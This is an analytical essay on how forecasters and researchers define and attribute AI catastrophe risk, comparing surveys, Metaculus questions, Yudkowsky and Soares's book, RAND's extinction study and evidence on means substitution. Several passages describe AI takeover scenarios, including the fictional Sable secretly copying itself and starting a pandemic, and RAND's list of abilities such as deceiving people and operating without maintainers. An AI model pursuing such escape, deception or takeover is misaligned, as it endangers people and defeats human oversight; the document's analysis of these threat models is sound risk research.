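Smaller forecasting projects have written quite different AI rules. The online prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* counts an incident only if it is a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output and would not have happened without the AI. The second condition is the but-for test applied to AI. The rule would cover the invented event, and also a terrorist's attack if the terrorist could not have carried it out without an AI system's help, unless the terrorist's own decision makes the result too indirect.

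Another market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, excludes most misuse. The AI's actions must be unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators, and incidents in which the operators knew of the risks but ignored them do not count. The invented event qualifies if nobody at the company could reasonably have predicted it, but not if the managers had read a warning about the system and carried on. This distinction makes some sense as a rule about blame, but it means forecasters must also predict whether the operators will have known of the risks.

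Later work by the Forecasting Research Institute has used broad definitions. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a follow-up study of 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. Participants estimated the chance of a group of bad outcomes, including human extinction caused by AI and cases in which an AI system, "either through misuse or misalignment", at least halved the human population and greatly reduced well-being. The worried participants put the chance of some such outcome in the next 1,000 years at 40 percent, and the sceptics at 30 percent. Under this definition, a terrorist attack that killed half of humanity with an AI system's help would count towards AI risk, as would a similar attack by a misaligned system.

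In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This time it asked about both AI-related catastrophes and catastrophes from any cause, including AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, if AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a 10 percent chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 15 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about 67 percent if AI advances rapidly and about 30 percent if it advances slowly.

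AI's share cannot exceed 100 percent, because the total from all causes includes every AI catastrophe. But the other risks together may make up more than the remaining third, because some catastrophes may count toward both AI and another risk. If the institute had asked about nuclear weapons in the same way, experts might have given them a share of 40 percent without contradicting themselves.

The panel disagreed about what makes a catastrophe AI-related. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. The survey's summary refers in one place to a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and in others to an "AI-related" one, which is a much broader category. If generals use AI software to plan a nuclear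 war that they would have fought anyway, the war is AI-related but fails the but-for test. The entanglement argument would also make electricity the leading catastrophic risk. Part of the 67 percent probably reflects how forecasters understood the question rather than how dangerous they think AI is.

### The tournament's estimates for 2100

The 2022 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar gives these medians for the superforecasters:

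| Superforecasters' medians, by 2100 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

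The experts were more worried. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent and of extinction from AI at 3 percent. For engineered pathogens, the median biological risk expert put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent and of extinction at 1 percent, though only seven answered. Funders had feared that a debate about pandemics might spread dangerous ideas, so the organizers put the pathogen questions in separate surveys, where nobody had to explain their answers. Across all the experts, the median chance of catastrophe from any cause was 20 percent, and of extinction 6 percent.

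Comparing the last two rows of the table can't show whether forecasters counted many catastrophes under both AI and nuclear weapons. Such double counting might be expected to make the separate risks add up to more than the total, and they add up to less. But the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median total, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose there are only two risks, which never overlap, and three forecasters. Anna gives AI 1 percent and nuclear weapons 9 percent, Ben gives them 9 percent and 1 percent, and Carla gives each 2 percent. Their totals are 10, 10 and 4 percent. The median for each risk is 2 percent, so the two medians add up to 4 percent, while the median total is 10 percent.

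The total also covers causes that have no row of their own, and more than one catastrophe could happen in a century. A nuclear war in 2040 and an unrelated AI catastrophe in 2080 would make both questions resolve yes, even if everyone agreed on what caused each one.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute counts 38 out of 172, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. (The 172 presumably counts different dates separately.) The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. That gives little reason to prefer either group's figures for 2100, and it cannot show whether the two groups attributed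 catastrophes in the same way.

### Why the shares can exceed 100 percent

Double counting is easier to see on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a set of conditional questions about whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure, nuclear war, bioengineering, or another cause. A catastrophe means that the world's population falls by at least 10 percent within five years. One person collected the answers, which add up to 132 percent: AI at 34, nuclear war at 30, bioengineering at 27, other risks at 21, natural pandemics at 11, climate change and geoengineering at 6, and nanotechnology at 3.

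The AI share has since fallen. It was 35 percent in October 2024, on a copy of the question, and 28 percent in August 2025. In June 2026 it was 25 percent, with 468 forecasters, according to Metaculus. If the other six figures had not changed, all seven would now add up to 123 percent.

A sum over 100 percent is not necessarily an error, because a catastrophe can have more than one cause. Here, a cause is something without which the catastrophe would not have happened. Suppose that, of 100 equally likely catastrophes, AI is a cause of 50, nuclear weapons of 40 and a pathogen of 35, which adds up to 125. AI and nuclear weapons are both causes of 12, AI and a pathogen of 15, and nuclear weapons and a pathogen of 3. Each of these figures for pairs includes the two catastrophes that have all three causes.

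To find how many catastrophes have at least one of the three causes, one adds the single causes, subtracts the pairs, and adds back the triple:

(50 + 40 + 35) − (12 + 15 + 3) + 2 = 97

Mathematicians call this the inclusion-exclusion principle. A catastrophe with two causes is counted twice in the first sum, as a firearm homicide is in the death statistics. One with all three causes is counted three times in that sum and subtracted three times with the pairs, so it has to be added back once. The remaining 3 of the 100 catastrophes have some other cause. The causal shares, including "other", therefore add up to 128 percent, although each is correct.

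Each share measures how many catastrophes people could prevent by removing that cause and nothing else. Removing AI would prevent 50, and removing nuclear weapons would prevent 40. Removing both would prevent 78, because 12 catastrophes needed both causes and are counted in both shares. Dividing a budget as if the shares didn't overlap would therefore be a mistake. To get shares that don't overlap, one has to put each catastrophe under a single heading, for example by always filing it under its source.

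Catastrophes with two sufficient causes, by contrast, lower the sum. If an AI system attacks with two weapons and either would have been enough, neither weapon is a but-for cause, so the catastrophe adds nothing to either one's share. On a list that contained only weapons, the shares could add up to less than 100 percent.

### An estimate that half of AI risk is biological

A contributor to an online forum used the 132 percent to estimate how much of AI risk is also biological risk. The contributor treated the extra 32 percentage points as overlap between the categories, and guessed that about half of the 27 points for bioengineering, rounded to 15, would also count as AI catastrophes. Those 15 points are 44 percent of AI's 34, so almost half of AI risk would also be biological. The remaining overlap of roughly 15 points would perhaps be between AI and nuclear war.

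The contributor found this result suspiciously high and warned against drawing conclusions from it. If all 32 points were overlap with AI, almost all AI risk would also belong to another category, which the contributor found suspicious too.

The "almost half" comes from the contributor's guess, not from the forecasts. If the contributor had guessed that a third of the bioengineering risk involved AI, the overlap would have been 9 points and the biological part would have been 26 percent of AI risk, while the total would still have been 132. The excess could also include overlaps that don't involve AI, such as a nuclear war that causes a climate catastrophe. In the example of the 100 catastrophes, the excess was 28 although only 26 catastrophes had more than one cause, because the two with three causes each added 2 to it.

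More seriously, the excess may not be overlap, because different people answered the different questions. In August 2025 the AI question had 410 forecasters, while copies of the other questions show 175 for nanotechnology, according to Metaculus, and 30 for "other risks". People tend to answer questions about the dangers that interest them. If those most worried about AI answer the AI question and those most worried about war answer the nuclear one, the shares will exceed 100 percent even if every forecaster believes that each catastrophe has exactly one cause. Measuring the overlap would require asking the same people about AI, pathogens, and catastrophes that involve both.

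### Cotra's comparison of AI and biology

The overlap matters to people choosing which risk to work on. In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, put existential risk at 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology. A reader asked whether the biology figure included biological catastrophes caused by AI misuse or misalignment.

Cotra replied that she was largely relying on someone else for the biological figures and could only guess what they covered. She guessed that they included people who use AI to invent worse pathogens and then release them, deliberately or by accident, but not a misaligned AI system that used a biological weapon in an attempt to take over. On this reading, each catastrophe is counted once, according to its source, so the terrorist's attack counts as biological risk and the hypothetical event as AI risk.

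She also noted that her comparison somewhat understates the value of working on biology, since defences against pathogens would help against even a pathogen built by a misaligned AI. She did not think the distortion was huge, because biological weapons are only one route to an AI takeover.

Whether she is right depends on how much of the AI risk involves a pathogen and how often a system that lost its pathogen would still succeed by other means, and nobody knows either number. The middle of each range is 25 percent for AI and 2 percent for biology, which makes the AI risk 12.5 times as large. If a fifth of the AI risk involves a pathogen, the risk that better defences might affect rises by 5 percentage points, from 2 percent to 7, and the AI risk is less than four times as large. But defences remove those 5 points only if the system has no other way to succeed, which is the same check that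 the tournament's organizers proposed for nuclear weapons. If the system would still succeed by other means four times out of five, even perfect defences would remove only 1 of the 5 points. The risk that defences could affect would then be 3 percent, and the AI risk would be about eight times as large.

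## Yudkowsky and Soares, and RAND: judging the danger by the AI or by each weapon

How often an AI system would succeed after losing its first weapon depends partly on how many other weapons would work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a sufficiently capable AI system would find some way to kill everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Nate Soares is its president. Also in 2025, researchers at RAND, an American institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, considered weapons one at a time and asked whether an AI system could wipe out humanity with each. Both works are about extinction, which would involve far more deaths than the invented event.

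### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky explained the idea behind the book's argument years earlier, in the essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He asked what it meant to believe in Garry Kasparov's intelligence when he could not predict Kasparov's chess moves. Suppose Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too poor a player to tell their levels apart, and his best guess at the next move would be the same for either man. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and trusts him to succeed. He compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict the driver's turns but still expects to arrive.

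Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players. They consider the outcome an "easy call", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Which technologies the system would use is a "hard call", in a passage quoted by Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

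1. Unless somebody stops them, companies will build a superintelligence.
2. With anything like current methods, developers cannot choose its goals, and it will end up with strange ones.
3. Those goals will bring it into conflict with people, for whom it will have little use.
4. The world offers many ways to defeat and kill everyone, and the system needs only one of them.
5. A superintelligence would be far better than people at finding such ways and at getting round their defences.
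6. Therefore everyone will die, though nobody can say how.

Step 4 of the argument moves from the system's skill to the outcome. But skill predicts the winner of a game only when the position contains ways to win. A careful child can draw with a genius at noughts and crosses, because sensible play can't be beaten. Kasparov's skill would not help him much if he had only his king left and Mr. G still had a queen. Quirk warns that readers can get so caught up in the implausibility of one scenario that they forget how many other routes there are, which is a fair warning if those routes exist.

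Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters to a story about a superhuman system called Sable. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes their caveats that the story is only an example. In the fullest summary, Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Sable secretly steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It only later improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

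Sable is not yet fully superintelligent when it starts its pandemic, and Kraus points out that better security at the laboratories might have made the pandemic hard to start. At that stage, the choice of method does limit the system. Kraus also finds it implausible that nobody in the story ever suspects an AI system of causing the plague.

The book's title slightly overstates Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. People know that poison kills because it has killed before, but no superintelligence has fought anybody yet, so confidence in the outcome has to come from the argument.

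### How far the world resembles chess

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and agrees that people may be unable to design its values reliably. It considers the weakest part of the argument to be the claim that the AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, but wars and living organisms regularly surprise even the cleverest people, who then have to run slow experiments to find out what works.

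Chess players also start with equal pieces, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. But a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The reviewer observes that the physicists and mathematicians who helped the Allies win the Second World War did not end up in power, because putting their ideas into practice took a government's resources.

Chess ratings give a rough idea of how much a handicap matters. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the chess program AlphaZero has an estimated strength of about 3,500 on the Elo scale, and a pawn is worth about 200 points. If it started four pawns down, it would therefore play at about 2,700. That is the usual level of a grandmaster, according to titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* The conversion is crude, but it shows that a program far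 better than any human can still lose from a bad enough position, and nobody knows how large a handicap a rogue AI system would face.

In a line that Kraus quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares instead liken humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. This comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, because the modern army already has its weapons, while the AI system would first have to build or steal some. The system could also reduce its handicap by earning money and hiring people, as the one in the invented event does. It is hard to judge from chess whether it could do so before anyone noticed.

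The Understanding AI reviewer adds that a person can avoid a humiliating loss to a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. Similarly, people facing a rogue system could get help from other AI systems. In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those systems either, and that the systems might cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Their reply depends on step 2, the claim that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals. Kraus thinks that alignment may be easier than they expect, and that it may not need to be perfect to stop AI systems from colluding.

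These objections are about what the AI system can do, whichever weapon it uses, so a critic can reject the book's conclusion and still agree that the system is the right thing to study.

### An argument that leaves out the method

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deliberately leave out how AI would destroy humanity. They analyze an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, so they describe four "survival stories", two for each premise. The first premise is false if scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or if people ban the research. The second is false if the powerful systems have goals that leave humanity alone, or if people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

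In a footnote they say they will not focus on exactly how AI systems would destroy humanity, and they do not compare the likelihood of military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or other means. They prefer survival stories because people naturally call descriptions of how humanity might die speculative, and asking how humanity will survive makes the sceptics speculate too.

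However, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's definition of "extremely powerful" brings back the question of means. They use the term for AI with the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A brilliant system with no adequate way to kill people would not qualify, so their first premise includes the claim that adequate means exist. They defend that premise partly by arguing that systems of roughly human intelligence could pose an existential threat, but their other main points are that AI could improve itself and that human-level systems will probably arrive soon. Their list has no separate story for someone who expects very clever AI but doubts that it could kill everyone.

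This could affect the probability of doom, which they estimate by asking how likely all four stories are to fail. If, to use invented numbers, each story has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is one in sixteen. A fifth story, in which AI systems are very intelligent but no adequate means exists, would halve that probability if it also had a 50 percent chance of failing.

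### RAND's three scenarios

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it.

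RAND's researchers asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. They examined three dangers that people often regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They counted only the death of every human being, so a collapse of civilization did not qualify.

Vermeer's team judged nuclear weapons the least likely to cause extinction. They concluded that even an AI that controlled every warhead in the world would probably leave survivors who might rebuild the species. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints.

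The finding on pathogens was less clear. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle to an AI system causing extinction this way would be communities that isolated themselves. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The passages of the report quoted in The Sociable are more guarded, saying that the researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely and could not rule it out.

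The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to make the climate unlivable. The researchers thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but that gases with a much stronger warming effect could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they said it was unclear how AI might help cause it.

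That qualification raises the same question as the invented event. If people could heat the planet this way without AI, the danger counts as one from weapons whether or not anyone builds a rogue system. Vermeer similarly writes that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the gases and better pandemic surveillance, as well as AI safety research. He rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits.

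### What every route would need

RAND's researchers began with weapons but ended with a list of four abilities that an AI system would need in all three scenarios. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it did, and keep working after its human maintainers were gone. Vermeer's team concluded that a system lacking any of these would fail, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

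The list matters for the claim that there are many routes and only one has to work. Suppose there are 20 routes, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. The probability that at least one works is 1 minus 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 88 percent. But if every route also requires the system to run without human maintainers, and the chance that it can do so is only 20 percent, the overall probability is 20 percent of 88 percent, or just under 18 percent. Adding more weapons could not raise it above 20 percent.

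A developer who keeps a system from gaining one of these shared abilities therefore reduces the danger from every weapon. RAND's approach supports this kind of work on the AI system just as well as the chess argument does, and arguably better, because it identifies which abilities to look for.

Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the first item on the list. In their online answer about AI keeping people alive, they expect a superintelligence to consume the Earth's resources for some other goal, killing humanity as a side effect, much as animals die when a builder clears a forest. RAND's researchers concluded that extinction was implausible in their three scenarios unless an actor deliberately sought it. Both views could be right, because an AI system that covered the planet with power plants would not be using the means RAND studied in any of those scenarios.

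### Killing everyone and taking control

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND's researchers gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. In its view, they had tried to predict what something much cleverer than themselves would do.

The Observatory's other objection is that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

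This is a good reason to treat loss of control as easier to bring about than extinction. The example is less helpful on how an AI system would take control. The bombers belonged to an army that had already invaded, and the Dutch were surrendering to the whole army. An AI system would need some comparable threat, and the example doesn't show how it would get one. Still, many more things can frighten a government into surrender than can kill every human being, so it is more plausible that there are many adequate means of takeover than of extinction. Even if RAND's calculations about survivors are all correct, they could have little bearing on whether an AI system could take control.

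Estimates are harder to compare because writers count different outcomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of human autonomy as ways humanity fails to survive. They do not count a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people much freedom in their personal lives.

### titotal and Manheim on biological weapons

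The forum question *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?*, whose author guessed that almost half of AI risk might be biological, also started an argument about which weapons an AI system could use. A commenter called titotal estimated that AI risk and biological risk overlap by nearly 100 percent in the near and medium term. Biotechnology seemed to titotal to be the only way an AI system had any decent chance of causing extinction in that time.

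titotal had looked into molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, and thought it at least 60 years away and possibly unachievable. Nuclear weapons also looked like a difficult plan. Few countries have large enough arsenals, and all of them require people to carry out a launch. The likeliest nuclear route, titotal thought, was to convince a government falsely that it was under attack. titotal also said openly that this view did not allow for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly make themselves far more capable.

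An overlap of nearly 100 percent here means that almost all AI extinction risk is also biological risk. The reverse does not follow, because natural pandemics and laboratory accidents would still happen without AI.

David Manheim, who works on biological risk, disagreed. He thought AI systems near human level might help sophisticated attackers make biological weapons, but that such attackers are few and face many safeguards. He also doubted that anyone could design a disease that would kill everyone while people were trying to stop it. He thought humanity was vulnerable to much more capable systems in so many ways that closing off one route would hardly matter. He wrote that if a misaligned superintelligence wanted to kill everyone, "the specific method isn't really a limiting factor".

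*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* contrasts pathogens, which can attack only human bodies, with AI systems, which can attack computers, infrastructure, and social and economic systems. This contrast supports Manheim on this point. But when titotal asked which other routes would work better than biological weapons, Manheim named none. He answered that any of many things might allow a takeover once a system had enormous resources, and that he did not know how capable it would need to be.

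titotal was talking about the next few decades without an intelligence explosion, and Manheim's remark about method concerned superintelligence, so a person could accept both claims. They do disagree about the near term, where titotal saw one feasible route to extinction and Manheim doubted that even this one would work.

### Red targets and scarlet targets

The philosophical idea of proportionality can help us choose between saying "the AI system killed them" and "the AI system with a pathogen killed them", which the but-for test does not settle. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. As *Proportionality* (2021) explains, Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo says she pecked because the target was red. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

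A proportional cause includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more. If the trainer had taught another pigeon to peck only at scarlet, the right explanation for that bird's peck would be "because it was scarlet", since "because it was red" would leave out a necessary detail.

An attack by an AI system with a pathogen is one kind of attack by an AI system. If the system would have killed as many people with another weapon, the pathogen is an unnecessary detail, and "the AI system" is the better explanation of the deaths. If only a pathogen would have worked, the better explanation is "the AI system with a pathogen". titotal's view of the near term therefore favors the explanation that includes the pathogen, and Manheim's view of superintelligence favors the one that leaves it out.

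In some cases, the proportional cause includes both the AI system and a general type of weapon. If a system could succeed with either a pathogen or nuclear missiles, but with nothing else, the proportional cause is "an AI system with a weapon of mass destruction". But if the system released a pathogen that several terrorist groups had been about to release that same week, the AI system would be the unnecessary detail, and "someone released a pathogen" would explain the deaths better.

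The right description also depends on the effect being explained. An AI system might have 20 ways to take control of a country and only one way to cause extinction. If it did both with a single pathogen, "the AI system" would better explain the takeover, while "the AI system with a pathogen" would better explain the extinction. This is one reason RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory can disagree about how much the same pathogen matters.

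Yablo also made the stronger claim that the scarlet color did not cause Sophie to peck. By the same reasoning, whenever the AI system had another adequate weapon, the pathogen attack did not cause the deaths. A doctor treating the victims would find this absurd. Choosing a heading requires only the weaker claim that the proportional explanation is more useful.

### Whether a threat needs a stated method

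Critics often ask how exactly an AI system would kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asked this in September, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned of the danger. The answers it gathered were general, such as biological or chemical weapons, a huge cyberattack on infrastructure, or a concentration of power that brings down civilization. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes the complaint that writers mostly describe extinction risk vaguely and seldom explain, step by step, how today's systems would become a catastrophic threat. A reader of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* likewise thought the Observatory should have begun with a strategy that RAND had missed.

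Critics object partly that a threat with no stated method cannot be tested. If a critic shows that nanotechnology would not work, a defender can answer that the system would use something else, and can say the same about the next weapon. Showing that particular methods fail therefore cannot refute the claim that some method exists. By contrast, one workable scenario would refute RAND's hypothesis, but showing that three scenarios are unworkable cannot prove it.

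Yudkowsky anticipated the charge of untestability in *Belief in Intelligence*, where he asks whether his belief about Kasparov is "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance". It is not, because it predicts who will win, and a series of losses to Mr. G would count against it. Researchers can likewise set AI systems against human experts in contests where the systems have fewer resources and incomplete information. They do not have to predict how a system would win. If more capable systems kept losing such contests, the chess argument would be weaker.

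Researchers can also test for the abilities that many routes share. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. Before they could, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, concealing their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A laboratory can measure progress on all of these without choosing a weapon. (Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.)

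These tests provide evidence about skill, but not much about whether a skilled system would have adequate means in the world. Kasparov played many games on the same kind of board, but there is no record of contests for control of the world. Studies like RAND's are still needed to assess whether such means exist, though they can never cover every method.

A detailed story is a poor substitute for such evidence, because each added step makes it less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. So even if Sable's story is improbable, extinction by some other route may not be.

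But the general claim cannot be more probable than all the particular methods added together. Suppose someone thinks that a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would have a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. If pathogens, nuclear weapons and every other listed method account for 30 percentage points, at least 60 must come from methods that nobody has listed. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept this, since a cavalry officer in 1825 could not have listed the weapons of a modern army, but titotal, who expects biology to be the only feasible route for decades, would not. Neither side has much data, and Axios quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Any danger from unlisted methods has to be counted under AI, because no one can assign it to a particular weapon in advance.

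## Coal gas, hijackings and the AI 2027 pathogen: whether removing a weapon removes the danger

Whether a weapon is a real part of the cause or only a detail depends largely on what the agent would do without it. Nobody can safely test this on an AI system able to kill on a large scale, but researchers have studied what people did when a means of killing or taking hostages became hard to use. The results differed in two of the best-known cases.

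### Coal gas in England and Wales

In the 1950s, British homes burned coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. About half of all suicides in England and Wales involved this gas. Over the next two decades, the gas industry switched to gas with little or no carbon monoxide, mainly for commercial reasons. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives the suicide counts that the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew published in 1988. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

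| Suicides in England and Wales | 1958 | 1977 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic gas | 2,637 | 8 | −2,629 |
| All other methods | 2,661 | 3,936 | +1,275 |
| Total | 5,298 | 3,944 | −1,354 |

If everyone who made up the rise in other methods would otherwise have used gas, substitution cancelled just under half of the fall. The true share was probably smaller, because much of that rise came too early to be substitution. In 1963 gas accounted for about 40 percent of 5,714 suicides, and other methods for roughly 3,430. By 1975 the total was 3,693, with almost none by gas. Over those twelve years, gas suicides fell by nearly 2,300, while suicides by other methods rose by only about 260.

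Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, broke down suicide rates for 1960 to 1971 by age and sex, for England and Wales and for Scotland. Gas suicides fell markedly in every group as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Kreitman checked whether changes in how officials classified deaths, or deaths recorded as accidents, could have produced the pattern. He concluded that the drop in carbon monoxide was probably the explanation, and that neither better psychiatric care nor voluntary organizations could have had such an effect. But suicide by other methods generally increased, sharply in some groups.

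Part of that increase may have been unrelated to gas. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found that suicide by other methods rose and fell with unemployment. The correlation between 1955 and 1980 was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two series that both rise over a couple of decades will correlate. Kreitman and Platt thought the connection was probably largely indirect.

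People also differed in how readily they switched methods. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000) re-examined the figures for 1950 to 1975 in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* and found that a rise in fatal overdoses partly offset the fall in gas suicides among women and younger men. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly, and suicides by all the remaining methods fell. Doctors prescribed the relevant medicines to older men more often than to younger ones, so having another method available was not enough to make older men use it.

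The record from other countries is less clear. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell from 14 per million people in 1962 to 0.4 in 1973, but the overall suicide rate rose from about 66 per million to 86 (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, 2021). Clarke and Mayhew argued that Dutch suicide was rising anyway and that the rise hid the benefit of the safer gas, though they could not rule out substitution. Lester's regression on the Dutch figures found signs of substitution, while a similar study of Scotland found none. Substitution cannot explain most of the Dutch rise in suicides by other methods, which was about 34 per million, because only about 14 per million people had been dying by gas in 1962.

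Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries on restricting gas, pesticides, medicines and other poisons. They concluded that suicides by the restricted poison usually fell without an equivalent shift to other methods. Removing a common and lethal method has therefore saved many lives, even though some people switch to another.

### Metal detectors in airports

In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors to stop hijackers. A 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, so by that measure alone the detectors were a clear success.

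Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorism (terrorism involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, then estimates how much each series shifted when each of six policies took effect. They estimated that the detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, hostage sieges, and assassinations.

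Enders estimated that other complicated attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings about one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Casualties may even have risen, because terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023). Their paper, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, also notes that after the United States strengthened security at its embassies, terrorists attacked embassy grounds less often and American diplomats elsewhere more often.

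Some hijackers got past the detectors instead of switching to other attacks. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, when hijackers carried fake weapons or ones the detectors could not find. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that governments have to keep updating such barriers.

The one-for-one figure is uncertain. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. The summary says that detectors reduce hijackings, but only that there *may* be a substitution effect. In February 1973, a month after the detectors arrived, the United States and Cuba also agreed to return or punish hijackers, and quarterly data can hardly separate the effects of the two changes. An equal number of extra kidnappings also doesn't show that the same people switched, since many hijackers of the period wanted a free trip to Cuba, which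 they couldn't have got by kidnapping a businessman.

### Why the two groups differed

A suicidal crisis often passes, so any delay gives the person time to change their mind or get help. Lim and colleagues point out that many attempts are impulsive and that people are often discouraged when their preferred method is unavailable. Lester adds that many people say they would consider only one method.

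A terrorist group usually pursues a political aim for years. It can recruit, plan, and learn from failed attacks, and it cares much less about the method than about the result. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler explain that a hijacking and a kidnapping can bring the same ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity. A group that can no longer do one therefore loses little if it can still do the other.

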